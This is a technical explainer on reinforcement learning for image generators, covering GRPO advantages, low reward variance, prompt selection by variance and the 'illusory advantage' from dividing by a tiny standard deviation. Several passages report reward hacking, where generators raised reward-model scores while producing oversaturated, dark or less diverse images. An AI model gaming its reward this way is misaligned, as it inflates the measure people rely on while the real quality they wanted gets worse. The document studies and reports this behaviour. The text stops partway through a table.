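# Win-rate rewards and reward scaling when image-model reinforcement learning has low reward variance

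## How does an image generator learn from a preference score?

Reinforcement learning improves a text-to-image generator after its initial training. The generator makes several images for one prompt, and a second model, called the reward model, scores each image as a stand-in for human preference. Training then makes the generator more likely to produce images like the high scorers. The generator learns from the differences between the scores, so low reward variance, when all the images for a prompt receive nearly the same score, is a problem. Two kinds of remedy have been proposed. Win-rate rewards replace an image's score with the share of comparisons it wins against the other images for its prompt. Reward scaling changes the numerical size or the curve of the scores. Both change the weight that each image carries in the training update.

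### Making an image in steps

Most current image generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes both as gradually turning random noise into a picture, with coarse structure appearing early and fine detail late.

The version that matters most here is rectified flow. During initial training, the developers take a real picture x_0 and a field of pure noise x_1 and mix them:

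x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t x_1, with t between 0 and 1.

A neural network receives the mixture, the value of t and the text prompt, and learns to predict the velocity x_1 − x_0, the direction from the picture to the noise. To generate a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise at t = 1, then repeatedly gets the predicted velocity and takes a small step against it until t reaches 0. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-matching generator, takes 40 steps by default.

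### Why the steps need randomness

A standard flow-matching sampler solves an ordinary differential equation (ODE), so the starting noise and the prompt fully determine the picture. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this is a problem for reinforcement learning. First, the model has to try variations to find out which score better, and a deterministic sampler can vary only the starting noise. Second, the training rule needs the probability that the model would take a given denoising step, which takes a lot of computation when the sampler is deterministic.

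Two methods published in May 2025, Flow-GRPO and *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025), solved both problems in the same way. *DanceGRPO* also covered older diffusion models and video generators. Both methods replace the ODE with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which adds a little fresh noise at every step. Extra noise alone would spoil the picture, so the SDE also corrects the velocity to keep the overall distribution of half-finished images at each moment the same as in the original sampler.

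Each denoising step is now a draw from a Gaussian bell curve. The network's prediction sets the curve's centre and the chosen noise level sets its width, so the probability of any step can be calculated from how far the result landed from the centre. Xue and colleagues got markedly worse results when they lowered the noise level on FLUX, a large flow-based generator, but levels above 0.3 sometimes left visible noise in the images after training.

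With randomness added, denoising fits the standard form of a reinforcement learning problem. The state at each step is the prompt, the time and the partly denoised image. The action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The model receives a reward only once, when the image is complete.

The two methods differ in some practical details. Liu and colleagues used 10 denoising steps during training and 40 afterward, because the rougher images were informative enough to learn from. In DanceGRPO, Xue and colleagues started all images of a prompt from the same initial noise, because they found that different starting noise made the training of video generators unstable. These images therefore differ only because of the noise added during denoising.

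### From human choices to a score

The data behind most reward models are choices: a person sees two images of the same prompt and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns such choices into scores. It assigns each image a number r and sets

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. As *Preference-Based Alignment of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) describes, developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, adjusting it until the choices people made are as probable as possible under the formula. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to both changes no prediction. A score therefore has meaning only relative to the scores of other images for the same prompt.

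Four reward models recur in the experiments on image generators:

- **CLIPScore.** Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, measured how well a text fits an image by comparing the vectors that CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned web images, computes for each; no human preferences go into it.
- **HPSv2.** Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, fine-tuned CLIP on 798,090 choices between images.
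- **PickScore.** Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, fine-tuned CLIP on more than half a million choices by users of a web app, who judged images of prompts they had written themselves.
- **UnifiedReward.** Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, fine-tuned a vision-language model, which reads images and answers in text, on about 236,000 human and synthetic judgements of images and videos.

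HPSv2 and PickScore use the Bradley-Terry formula in a slightly different notation. Their predicted probability that image 1 wins is exp(s_1) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2)), and dividing top and bottom by exp(s_1) gives sigmoid(s_1 − s_2).

CLIPScore, HPSv2 and PickScore each return a pointwise score, which is a number for a single image. HPSv2 and PickScore were trained on human comparisons between images, but after training they take only one image and its prompt as input. UnifiedReward can also give a pointwise score, or it can act as a pairwise judge, which compares two images for the same prompt and picks the better one.

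None of these models reproduces human taste exactly. HPSv2 predicted 83.3% of choices correctly on its own test set, while two individual annotators agreed with each other 78.1% of the time. PickScore reached 70.5% on a measure that gives half credit for some ties, and human experts, who did not know what the original user had in mind, reached 68.0%. The models therefore match or beat a single outside judge, but they still get a substantial share of comparisons wrong, and a generator trained on their scores also learns from those errors.

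### One training step

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is the rule that turns scores into updates to the image generator. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for language models. GRPO uses the average reward of several attempts at the same task as the expected reward, whereas older methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) train an additional network to estimate it.

1. The generator makes G images from one prompt with the random sampler. These images form a group. Xue and colleagues used groups of 12 and processed 32 prompts at a time.
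2. The reward model scores each finished image, giving r_1 to r_G.
3. The training program computes an advantage for each image: A_i = (r_i − mean) / std, where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group.
4. The program adjusts the generator's weights. Denoising steps that led to an image with a positive advantage become more probable, and steps that led to an image with a negative advantage become less probable.

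The last item has a geometric meaning. At each step of generating an image, random noise pushes the half-finished picture off the centre of the bell curve. The update moves the centre towards where the picture landed if the final image scored high, and away from there if it scored low.

*Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that all the steps in generating an image share a single advantage. A good final image therefore gives every step equal credit, including steps that contributed nothing or did some harm. Training relies on averaging over many images to distinguish the steps that mattered.

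Two safeguards limit the size of the change. Clipping removes the incentive to push a step's probability further once it has moved more than a set fraction from its value at sampling time. The KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two probability distributions, grows as the generator drifts from a reference copy, usually the model before reinforcement learning.

Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, because the old and new probabilities are still identical. It matters only when a program makes several updates from the same images, and Xue and colleagues made four. In Flow-GRPO, the KL penalty at each step is the squared difference between the velocities that the two models predict, multiplied by a factor that depends on the time and the noise level. Xue and colleagues left the penalty out by default because they saw little difference in performance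 without it.

Suppose a reward model gives four images generated from one prompt the scores 9, 6, 5 and 4. The mean is 6. The squared differences from the mean are 9, 0, 1 and 4, which average 3.5, so the standard deviation is √3.5, or about 1.87.

| Image | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | +3 | +1.60 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0.00 |
| C | 5 | −1 | −0.53 |
| D | 4 | −2 | −1.07 |

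The update strongly reinforces the steps that produced A, and discourages those that produced D about twice as much as those that produced C. Image B contributes nothing because its score equals the mean, even though it scored higher than two of the other three. Under this rule, the update depends on the distances between scores as well as their order.

Subtracting the mean compares each image with the others made for the same prompt, so an easy prompt on which every image scores well does not make all of them more likely. Dividing by the standard deviation puts prompts with widely and narrowly spread scores on the same scale. The division is harmless in the invented group, where the gaps are large, but the scores within real groups are often nearly equal.

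### When the score rises and the images get worse

The procedure works well, judged by the rewards it optimises. When Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, accuracy rose from 63% to 95%. GenEval is a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether an image contains the right objects in the right number, colour and position. Accuracy in rendering requested text rose from 59% to 92%. Both of these rewards follow fixed rules. Gains in preference scores are harder to interpret. Xue and colleagues raised the average HPS-v2.1 score of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older generator, from 0.239 to 0.365 (HPS-v2.1 is a later release of HPSv2). Much later work builds on these two methods. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counted more than 200 papers in the line of research that Flow-GRPO opened, and *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement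 Learning* (2026) still gives the advantage formula above as the generic recipe.

A generator can learn to raise its score from the reward model without making images that people like better, or even while making worse ones. This is called reward hacking. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives two visible examples. Generators trained on HPSv2 drifted towards over-saturated colours, and with UnifiedReward, images turned unnaturally dark while scores climbed steadily. Xue and colleagues similarly found that generators trained on HPS-v2.1 alone tended to produce images with an unnatural, "oily" look.

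Researchers cannot see this problem in the training curve, because the reward keeps rising, so they need a measure that the generator was not trained to optimise. In the DanceGRPO experiments on FLUX, training on HPS-v2.1 alone raised that score from 0.304 to 0.372, but the CLIP score, which measures how well the image matches the prompt, fell from 0.405 to 0.376, and GenEval fell from 0.659 to 0.561. When the researchers added the CLIP score as a second reward, HPS-v2.1 rose less, to 0.343, but GenEval rose slightly from its starting point, to 0.687. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, however, training on HPS-v2.1 alone improved GenEval from 0.421 to 0.521.

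Reward hacking can also show up across a set of images even if each one looks fine by itself. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without the KL penalty, image quality held up but visual diversity collapsed. With a suitable penalty, they reached the same reward and kept the quality, but training took longer.

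## Why do images of the same prompt get almost the same score?

Images of the same prompt can get almost the same score for four reasons. Two are present before reinforcement learning begins. The reward model may be largely insensitive to the differences between the images, or the images may really be alike. The third is that training may have made the images more alike than they were at the start. The fourth is that a reward with a minimum and a maximum gives every image the same score when all of them fail or all of them pass. These ties occur throughout training, early on with prompts that are too hard and later with prompts that the generator has mastered.

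### Reward models that barely react

Images of the same prompt usually all show roughly what the text describes, so their CLIPScores differ little. In an appendix to *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with different images of the same prompt, each labelled with its CLIPScore and HPS-v2.1 score. The appendix shows individual prompts, not an average over many. They call the variance among such images extremely small and attribute it to reward models that give similar content similar scores and miss subtle differences. For their argument, they made up two groups of CLIPScores. The narrow group has scores of 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369, with a standard deviation of about 0.001, while the wider group ranges from 0.360 to 0.390, with a standard deviation of about 0.011.

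Wang and colleagues observed the same compression in HPSv2 and UnifiedReward. UnifiedReward is a vision-language model, so the problem is not limited to CLIP. *GARDO* (2025), a method against reward hacking, also starts from the observation that reward models often score comparable images so similarly that the group's standard deviation approaches zero.

*TTS-VAR* (2025) provides an indirect measurement. Its method uses a reward model during generation to favour the more promising of several unfinished images. In the smaller of two search settings, guidance by ImageReward, another model of human preference, raised the average ImageReward score from 1.25 to 1.41 and GenEval accuracy from 0.709 to 0.740. The average HPSv2 score rose only from 0.3069 to 0.3106, and guidance by HPSv2 produced a lower HPSv2 score than guidance by ImageReward did. The DanceGRPO training run on FLUX raised HPS-v2.1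 by 0.068, about eighteen times the HPSv2 gain from this search.

Reward models have no natural unit, so a gap of a few thousandths of a point is not necessarily negligible. *MixGRPO* (2025), a faster variant of Flow-GRPO, lists PickScores around 0.23, while *Curriculum Group Policy Optimization* (Li, Zang and colleagues, 2026) lists them around 23. The two scales differ because PickScore multiplies the CLIP similarity by a constant of roughly 100 before applying the Bradley-Terry formula. HPSv2 has a similar constant. With a factor of 100, a gap of 0.01 becomes a full point, which corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, while a gap of 0.001 corresponds to 52.5%, close to a coin toss. The gaps therefore look small partly because of the units, and a raw standard deviation means little without a comparison to the reward model's own error.

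Small score gaps can also be correct. If 55% of people prefer image A to image B, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points. Scores should be close when people have little preference, so compression is a fault only where people would see a difference that the scores don't reflect.

Whether a reward model's score reflects a difference between two images depends on its training data, because training constrains score differences only for the kinds of pairs that people judged. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), a benchmark of faithfulness to the prompt, compares the data behind several reward models. PickScore was trained on open-ended judgments and is built on CLIP, which represents composition only to a limited extent, so its score follows aesthetic appeal far more than the details of the prompt. If a prompt asks for four cats, an image with three may get nearly the same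 PickScore as an equally attractive image with four. ImageReward was trained on about 137,000 expert-annotated rankings that took prompt alignment into account, and its score depends more on the text. HPSv3, a successor to HPSv2 built on a vision-language model, was trained on about a million pairs of images from a wider range of generators, judged under guidelines that cover both looks and faithfulness.

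### One generator, one prompt, sometimes one starting noise

The images in a group come from the same model and prompt, which already limits how much they can differ. Some set-ups, such as DanceGRPO, also start them all from the same noise. *Fine-Grained GRPO for Precise Preference Alignment in Flow Models* (2025) does the same with groups of 12 images from FLUX. Coarse structure appears early, so images with the same starting noise tend to share a layout, and the noise added during denoising mostly changes surface detail.

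Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL*, compared shared with independent starting noise. Shared noise gave nearly identical layouts, less variety in the images' CLIP features and smaller differences in reward. They also worked out the consequence for training. Let ψ_k be the direction in which the weights would have to move to make image k more probable. At the start of an update, the group contributes the average of A_k ψ_k, where A_k is the advantage of image k. The advantages of a group sum to zero, so subtracting one fixed vector ψ̄ from every ψ_k changes nothing:

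(1/G) Σ A_k ψ_k = (1/G) Σ A_k (ψ_k − ψ̄).

Anything the images have in common cancels out of the update. If they share a layout, the update contains almost no information about layouts and adjusts details instead. Tan and colleagues link this to over-sharpened textures and irrelevant objects in trained generators. In their experiments, DanceGRPO-style training, which focuses on details, ended with lower CLIP and UnifiedReward scores than both the original FLUX model and a variant trained on groups of images that differed in coarse structure.

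*MixGRPO*, by contrast, reports better scores with shared starting noise than with independent noise: 0.367 against 0.342 on HPS-v2.1, 0.237 against 0.228 on PickScore, and 1.629 against 1.448 on ImageReward. A plausible reason is that GRPO can reinforce denoising steps but not the starting noise. When the starting noise varies, some images score higher because of the noise they started from, but GRPO credits the denoising steps that followed. Some of the spread in scores that independent noise adds is therefore not useful for training. The two results may be compatible, because all three measures in *MixGRPO* are preference scores, which may not reflect the loss of control over layout that Tan and colleagues describe.

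The amount of noise added during denoising also matters. When Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text, too little noise hampered exploration, and a noise level of 0.7 gave the best accuracy. Adding more noise does not reliably help. In *ExploreNet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) trained on GenEval2, which uses prompts with several requirements and checks each image by asking a vision-language model questions about it. When they multiplied the noise by 1.41 everywhere, the GenEval2 score fell from 0.498 to 0.437 in single runs, although seven of the eight other measures rose.

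ExploreNet is a second network that sets a separate noise scale for every element of the half-finished image at each step. Its reward is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Over three training runs, generators trained this way averaged 0.566 on GenEval2, compared with 0.496 for ordinary Flow-GRPO. Three human raters also preferred their images. With ties counted as half a win, ExploreNet won 67.2% of its comparisons, Flow-GRPO won 45.0% and the original model won 37.7%. ExploreNet learned to add the most noise to the parts of the image representation where a disturbance changed the picture most. The low spread in scores therefore depends partly on how the sampler is designed to add noise.

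### When every image passes or every image fails

Rule-based rewards produce exact ties. If each image passes with probability p, independently of the others, all G images get the same result with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, which *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls the silent-group rate. Every advantage in such a group is zero, so the generator gets no signal about which images were better.

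| Chance that one image passes | Silent groups of 12 | Silent groups of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05% | almost none |
| 10% or 90% | 28% | 8% |
| 1% or 99% | 89% | 79% |

Larger groups help with moderately hard and moderately easy prompts, but much less with very hard or very easy ones. The standard deviation of rewards in a mixed group depends only on the fraction of images that pass. It peaks at 0.5 when half of them pass and is 0.2 when only one of 24 does.

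The best counts of groups in which every sample gets the same reward come from language models. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained models on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards and found complete ties in 28% to 45% of training batches. Across 245 training configurations, the rate of ties early in training accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy. These percentages do not carry over directly to images, because a reward such as GenEval can give partial credit, for example for getting some of the requested objects right. Failed images can then get different scores, but images that all get the maximum score still tie.

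A prompt can also seem impossible when the model just rarely succeeds on it. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026), a study of generators trained with Flow-GRPO, identifies prompts on which the original model fails in all of 32 attempts. At 95% confidence, the true success rate on such a prompt could still be as high as 9%. At that rate, about 90% of groups of 24 images would contain at least one success. If the model fails 128 times in a row, the upper limit drops to 2.3%, and at that rate more than half of the groups would contain no successes.

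### Does the spread shrink during training?

Generators often produce less varied images as training goes on. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) reports that images become more uniform in the later stages, and attributes this partly to rewards that judge each image by itself. Once a generator has found one kind of picture that scores well, such a reward gives no extra credit for producing other kinds. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) shows that faces become markedly less diverse, and bodies distorted, when Flow-GRPO trains on PickScore. *STAGE* (2025) also found less diversity, especially late in training, in autoregressive generators, which produce an image piece by piece as a language model produces text. It recommends shorter runs.

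Optimising for a higher reward does not always make images of the same prompt less varied. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) tested diversity on 100 prompts with eight images each, after optimising for PickScore, ImageReward or an aesthetic score. The average perceptual distance between images of the same prompt did not collapse. However, that method optimises the noise from which generation starts, so the result does not show that ordinary GRPO training preserves variety.

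All of these studies measure how different the images look, not how much their scores vary. Two pictures can look quite different and score the same, while near-copies can score differently because of the one detail that a rule checks. *Curriculum Group Policy Optimization* reports the spread of scores directly. During training, the average standard deviation within groups fell steadily as the average reward rose, until both levelled off, with the reward high and the standard deviation low.

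This decline can occur even if the images have not become more alike. The main experiments in that paper use GenEval as the reward, which lies between 0 and 1. On such a scale, a group with mean score m can have a standard deviation of at most √(m(1 − m)), which shrinks as m approaches 1. The limit is 0.48 when the mean is 0.63, the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before training, and 0.20 when the mean is 0.96.

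The evidence that score spread really collapses during training is therefore weaker than the evidence that it is low from the start. It consists mainly of observations about visual variety and a curve with a ceiling. Measuring the within-group standard deviation of an unbounded preference score over a whole run would settle the matter, ideally with a second measure of how different the images look. The evidence for low initial spread also has gaps. *Expand and Prune* (2025) examined groups generated by the reference model and found a large fraction of the rewards close to the group's mean, but it defines "close" as a multiple of the group's own standard deviation. Any bell curve, wide or narrow, has 38% of its values within half a standard deviation of the mean, so the finding concerns the shape of the distribution more than its absolute width.

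### Choosing prompts whose images differ

If some groups of images are more useful for training than others, a training program can favor them. Sun and colleagues recommend filtering out prompts with low reward variance, though their experiments test a different remedy. *SuperFlow* (2025) generates more images for prompts with high reward variance at the current point in training, and fewer for the rest, whose rewards are nearly constant.

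A controlled test in *ExploreNet* supports the general idea. The researchers generated 16 images for each prompt and trained on only eight: those with the most widely spread scores, those with the most similar scores, or a random eight. The generator learned fastest from the widest spread and slowest from the narrowest, and this order held on eight of nine measures. Everything else stayed the same, including the mix of prompts, so differences in prompt difficulty cannot explain the result.

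*Curriculum Group Policy Optimization*, or CGPO, applies the principle to the choice of prompts. It takes high variance as a sign that the generator can sometimes meet a prompt's requirements but not yet reliably. The method works as follows:

1. Every prompt has a selection probability, which starts at 1. The program picks candidate prompts at random and accepts or rejects each according to its probability, until it has a batch of 48.
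2. The generator makes 24 images for each prompt, and training proceeds as in Flow-GRPO.
3. The program computes the variance V of each group's rewards and rescales it within the batch: (V − V_min) / (V_max − V_min). The widest group gets 1 and the narrowest gets 0.
4. A selected prompt's new probability is the average of its last three rescaled values. The probability of every other prompt rises by 1/N, where N is the number of prompts in the dataset, so that none stays neglected for good.

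An additional weight favours prompt categories with low average rewards, such as those that test counting or position. No one has to label prompts as easy or hard beforehand. Li, Zang and colleagues checked the effect on prompts that asked for different numbers of objects. Before step 1,100, most of the prompts with a high selection probability asked for three or four objects. Between steps 1,800 and 2,000, the emphasis was on six or seven, and after step 2,300 it was on nine or ten.

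On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, CGPO reached 96.1% on GenEval, against 94.4% for Flow-GRPO on the same eight GPUs. Selecting by variance contributed 0.73 percentage points of the gain, slowly bringing back neglected prompts 0.59, and weighting categories 0.36. More impressively, CGPO matched Flow-GRPO's best result in 160 GPU-hours, about half as many as Flow-GRPO needed. It also raised text-rendering accuracy from 0.92 to 0.95 and PickScore from 23.31 to 23.43 when those were the training rewards. On DPG Bench, a separate test with long prompts, it scored 85.5, only 0.1 points above Flow-GRPO.

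CGPO's two-point lead on GenEval calls for some caution because changing only the strength of the category weights moves its score between 0.94 and 0.96. At three of the five strengths tested, it scored 0.94, no better than Flow-GRPO.

In a preliminary experiment, the same researchers compared variance with other criteria for choosing prompts. They reduced the training set by each criterion, trained on the remaining prompts with Flow-GRPO, and measured GenEval accuracy.

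| Type of prompt | No training | Chosen by reward variance | Chosen by advantage magnitude | Chosen by several criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Colours | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Attributes | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Variance performed best, but nearly all of its lead over advantage magnitude comes from prompts about position. The comparison did not include a random subset of the same size, so it ranks the criteria but doesn't show that any of them works better than random selection.

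The meaning of "advantage magnitude" also depends on which standard deviation the code divides by. The paper gives the usual formula, which divides each group's advantages by the group's own standard deviation. Every group with any spread then has an average squared advantage of 1, which removes most of the information about how wide the group was. But CGPO builds on Flow-GRPO, whose code divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as noted in *CANDOR* (2026), a method that trains image generators without labelled data. *FewStepRL* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) does the same to avoid dividing by nearly zero when a group's rewards are equal. With a batch-wide divisor, large advantages occur mainly in groups with a large spread, so the two criteria would select many of the same prompts, and a three-point difference between them would be hard to interpret.

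### When variance is noise

Reward variance is a good guide when the reward is reliable. With a pass-or-fail check, a prompt's reward variance is p(1 − p), where p is the generator's success rate. This is largest when the generator succeeds half the time, so high variance means it has only partly mastered the prompt. GenEval comes close to this case, and most of the evidence for CGPO comes from GenEval.

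Learned preference scores contain errors. If the errors are independent of the images' true quality, the variance of the scores is the variance of the quality plus the variance of the errors. Suppose the images of one prompt have a quality variance of 4 and an error variance of 1, while those of another have a quality variance of 1 and an error variance of 5. The score variances are 5 and 6, so the program would choose the second prompt, even though most of its variance comes from errors. CGPO's gain on PickScore does not rule this out, because PickScore was both the training reward and the test.

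*Accelerating Inference of Masked Image Generators via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mixes up the two readings. It first describes a filter that drops prompts whose reward standard deviation exceeds a threshold, on the grounds that high variance indicates an uncertain reward model. It then describes the same filter as rejecting groups with low variance, because they give weak and noisy advantages. Either policy can make sense, but they discard opposite prompts.

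If scores follow a bell curve, the variance computed from 24 images has a typical error of about 30%, and from 12 images about 43%. CGPO reduces this error by averaging three measurements, but the older ones come from a generator that has since changed. Its rescaling also makes each prompt's probability depend on the rest of the batch, so one group with an exceptionally large variance pushes the probabilities of all the others towards zero.

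Another experiment in *ExploreNet* suggests that selecting images for a wide spread in one reward can lower other scores. Li, Han and colleagues generated 48 images per prompt and trained on the 24 with the widest spread of GenEval2 scores. Compared with ordinary Flow-GRPO, GenEval2 rose from 0.498 to 0.555, but HPS-v2.1 fell from 0.301 to 0.296 and HPSv3 from 8.31 to 8.20. These losses are small and come from single runs. The ExploreNet method, which widens the spread by redistributing the noise, lowered neither HPS score and needed half as many images.

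## What does low reward variance do to the update?

The effect of low reward variance depends on whether the training program divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. Without the division, small score gaps produce small advantages, and the update can become so weak that the generator barely learns. With it, a group with small gaps gets advantages as large as those of a group with big gaps, so the update stays at full strength even when the small gaps are only noise.

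### Without the division, the update fades

The aim of each update is to follow the gradient of the expected reward, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the average score fastest. For one prompt, let r be an image's score and let ψ again be the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that image more probable. The gradient g is the average of r times ψ over all the images the generator might produce. Making some images more probable makes others less probable, so ψ by itself averages to zero, and subtracting the mean score r̄ changes nothing:

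g = E[r ψ] = E[(r − r̄) ψ], where E stands for the average.

The right-hand side is the covariance between the score and ψ. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which limits how large the average of a product can be, puts a ceiling on it:

|g| ≤ σ × √E[|ψ|²], where σ is the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt.

*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui et al., 2026) proves this bound for language-model agents, but the argument does not depend on language. If the spread of a reward model's scores for a prompt is a tenth as large, so is the upper bound on the gradient.

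Rewards can vary widely and still produce a small gradient. For example, training cannot change the starting noise, so reward differences caused by that noise have no covariance with ψ and contribute nothing to the gradient on average.

*RAGEN-2* also sorted prompts into six equal-sized sets by reward variance and measured how much of the gradient came from the reward and how much from two other terms, a KL penalty and a bonus for varied output. The reward's part grew steadily with the variance, while the part from the other two terms was about the same in all six sets. The terms that ignore the reward therefore have more relative influence on low-variance prompts. An image generator trained with a KL penalty and without the division would have the same imbalance. On prompts with nearly equal scores, the update would mostly pull it back towards the reference copy.

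A further test in *RAGEN-2* gives weaker support. A language model with three billion parameters learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. Its best success rate was 44% after training on the half of the prompts with the most reward variance, and 29% after training on the half with the least. But it reached only 17% after training on all the prompts, so something other than the amount of variance must also have affected these results, possibly differences between runs.

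### Accurate rewards can still make training slow

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower bound on how long language models take to train when low reward variance weakens the gradient. Let V be the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), so if V is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

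Razin and colleagues show that low variance makes both the gradient and the higher derivatives small, so a gradient that starts small cannot grow quickly once training is under way. This limits how fast training can raise true quality as well as the reward model's score.

An accurate reward model can still produce low reward variance. Accuracy usually means the share of pairs that the model ranks in the right order, regardless of how far apart their scores are. Squeezing a perfect reward model's scores for all likely outputs together, without changing their order, would leave it 100% accurate but bring its variance close to zero. Razin and colleagues prove that training with such a model can take arbitrarily long. They also prove that an almost completely inaccurate reward model can raise true quality quickly if it scores one very good output much higher than everything else. This second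 result is for a contrived reward model and a simplified generator with a separate adjustable number for every possible output.

They tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. They trained it with RLOO, a method related to GRPO that subtracts the average reward of the other samples but does not divide by the standard deviation. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement. They trained five weaker reward models on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together. Multiplying all rewards by a constant c multiplies their variance by c², so they first put all the models on a common scale.

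| Reward model | Reward variance | Pairs of the language model's own outputs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained models | 0.314 to 0.630 | 59% to 66% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |
| ArmoRM, unsqueezed | 0.256 | 100% |

Training with the squeezed model raised the ArmoRM score much more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. After one pass through the training prompts, the correlation between reward variance and improvement was 0.98 for the score used in training and 0.83 for the ArmoRM score. Combining variance with accuracy raised the correlation with the ArmoRM gain to 0.94. These correlations come from six reward models, one of which was built to have low variance.

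For the first couple of passes, training on a weaker reward model raised the ArmoRM score faster than training on ArmoRM directly. With longer training, the gains from the weaker models levelled off sooner, and reward hacking could reverse them. In another experiment, with publicly available reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate and true quality did not improve correspondingly. High variance therefore speeds up learning to produce outputs the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

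The bound on training time does not carry over directly to image generators. Its proof assumes exact gradients, very small steps and a model that chooses among words, whereas an image generator samples denoising steps from a normal distribution. The proof also assumes that the update does not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Standard GRPO does, so making all of a reward model's scores 100 times smaller would barely change the advantages. Slow learning is therefore less of a danger for image generators trained with group normalisation.

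### With the division, every group has the same total weight

The variance σ² of a group is the average of the squared distances from its mean, so those squared distances add up to Gσ². Each advantage is a distance divided by σ. The squared advantages therefore add up to

Σ A_i² = Gσ² / σ² = G.

The size of the gaps between scores no longer affects the total squared advantage. For a group of 12 images, the total is 12 whether the scores differ by whole points or only in the fourth decimal place. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on language models that make recommendations, gives the total as G − 1 because it uses a slightly different definition of the standard deviation, but that total doesn't depend on the size of the gaps either.

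The effect is clearest in groups of two. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that dividing by the group's standard deviation then keeps only the sign of the gap between the two scores. The better image gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether their scores differ by 0.0001 or by 10.

Rounded scores can produce a similar result in larger groups. Suppose seven of eight images get the same score and the eighth scores one rounding step higher. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* calculates an advantage of 2.47 for the eighth image and −0.35 for each of the others. A pass-or-fail test that one image passes and seven fail gives the same advantages.

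*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) notes that exactly equal scores still give no useful advantage. The update therefore jumps from zero to full strength as soon as one score differs slightly. Programs add a small constant ε to the standard deviation, mainly to avoid dividing by zero, and this softens the jump a little. The total squared advantage becomes Gσ² / (σ + ε)², which is only about 17% lower than without ε when σ = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001.

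*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) shows that dividing by the group's standard deviation cannot produce an advantage larger in magnitude than √(G − 1), which is about 3.3 in a group of 12. If one image is badly broken and scores far below the rest, its advantage approaches −3.3, while each of the other 11 gets about +0.30. In this case, the division shrinks the differences among those 11 almost to nothing.

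### The illusory advantage

Wang and colleagues, in *Pref-GRPO*, use the term "illusory advantage" for a large advantage that results from dividing a negligible score gap by a tiny standard deviation. They regard it as a root cause of reward hacking in image generators. Their derivation leaves out clipping and the KL penalty and treats σ as a fixed number for each group. In simplified notation, it has three steps:

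1. Write each image's distance from the group's mean as Δr_i = r_i − r̄, so that its advantage is A_i = Δr_i / σ.
2. Write the group's contribution to the update as the average of the advantages times the directions: (1/G) Σ A_i ψ_i.
3. Insert the first expression into the second and move σ to the front: (1/σ) × (1/G) Σ Δr_i ψ_i.

The update doesn't grow when all the distances Δr_i in a group shrink by the same factor. If every distance is half as large, σ is half as large too. The factor 1/σ, by which the division magnifies each distance, then doubles, but the sum it multiplies halves, so the update stays the same. Wang and colleagues conclude from the factor 1/σ that the size of the gradient is proportional to 1/σ, but that would require the rest of the expression to stay the same as σ shrinks.

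Wang and colleagues illustrate the magnification with the HPSv2 scores of four images. The mean is 0.3494 and the standard deviation is about 0.0026.

| Image | HPSv2 score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3457 | −0.0037 | −1.442 |
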